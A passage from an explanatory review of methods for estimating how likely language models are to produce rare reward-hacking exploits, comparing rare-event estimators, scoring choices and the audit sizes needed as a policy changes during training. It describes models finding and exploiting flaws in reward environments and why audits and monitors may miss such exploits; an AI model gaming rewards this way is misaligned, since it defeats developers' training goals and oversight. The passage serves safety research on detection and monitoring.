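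Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and found a flaw in how Wu and Hilton had scored it. The original score is infinite when a method returns an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which no one would know in practice. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

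Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also proposed a method that reaches a rare event through a series of more likely ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for instance, is about as likely as 30 successive events that each have a probability of one half. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them, and varies the copies.

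The methods' ranking depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, extrapolation did better because its estimates tended to be too high. A developer worried about missing an exploit might reasonably prefer extrapolation despite its lower accuracy overall.

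Even the reference values were uncertain. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples, which gives a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a diagnostic that can't certify a model as safe. They tested it only on single tokens in very small models, while an exploit in a coding environment may take hundreds of tokens. They mention other 2026 work by Angell and colleagues that comes closer to measuring a policy's propensity. It estimates how often a model gives harmful answers to a fixed prompt by sampling from a version steered towards such answers. EleutherAI's donor model served a similar purpose and missed most of the early exploits.

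An audit of ordinary size that finds no exploits can't show whether a one-in-a-million exploit is likely to turn up in a run. A developer with a perfect estimator could learn that, but still couldn't predict when the exploit would appear.

### What a changing policy costs

Jones and colleagues, Wu and Hilton, and Parulekar and Liu all study models with fixed weights. Training changes the propensity, so a bound on its starting value doesn't bound the risk over the whole run. If the average propensity over the run is R times the starting value, bounding the chance of discovery at 5% requires 58RM clean responses from the starting policy.

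The number of clean responses needed depends heavily on the length of the run. If the propensity doubles every 100 steps, R is 3.4 for a 300-step run and 148 for a 1,000-step run. The 1,000-step run would need about 15 million clean responses if the propensity stayed fixed, and about 2.2 billion if it doubled at this rate. R can't be estimated by auditing the starting policy, because the audit contains no information about what training will reinforce. For this reason, Deng and colleagues argue that hacking can't be predicted from the starting policy alone.

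The developer could audit the policy again at regular checkpoints. Suppose a 300-step run has 30 checkpoints, and the propensity hardly changes in the ten steps after each one. To keep the chance of discovery at 5% in each interval, each audit would need only 58 times as many responses as the interval. But 30 intervals at 5% each give a 79% chance of at least one discovery. Keeping the whole run at 5% leaves each interval only one-thirtieth of the risk, so every checkpoint needs the full audit of 4.5 million responses. That totals about 135 million responses, or 1,750 times as many as the run.

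Responses from the run require no extra sampling, but older ones become less informative as the policy changes. If the propensity has been roughly constant for the last 50 steps, those steps contain 12,800 useful responses. If none of them contains an exploit, that record limits the chance of discovery to 5% for less than one further step.

Exploits that need hundreds of rewards take much less auditing to guard against. At k = 300, finding no exploits in a few steps' worth of responses would cover the next 300 steps if the propensity stayed constant. It won't stay constant once training starts to reward the exploit, but the audit is small enough that a developer can repeat it every few steps and watch for a rise. This works only if the detector recognises the exploit and the exploit doesn't spread between audits.

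Jones and colleagues suggest using their method as a monitor that tracks the highest probability found so far and refits the line as new data arrive. During training, the developer could measure the same prompts at successive checkpoints to see whether the most vulnerable ones were becoming more likely to produce an exploit. That might reveal a growing risk before any exploit had appeared, at least for known exploits whose probability the developer can calculate. Jones and colleagues didn't test this on a changing model, and they leave even changes in the kind of prompts to later work. The forecast would also need a second extrapolation, from past checkpoints to future ones, and that trend could change as soon as the model was first rewarded for an exploit.
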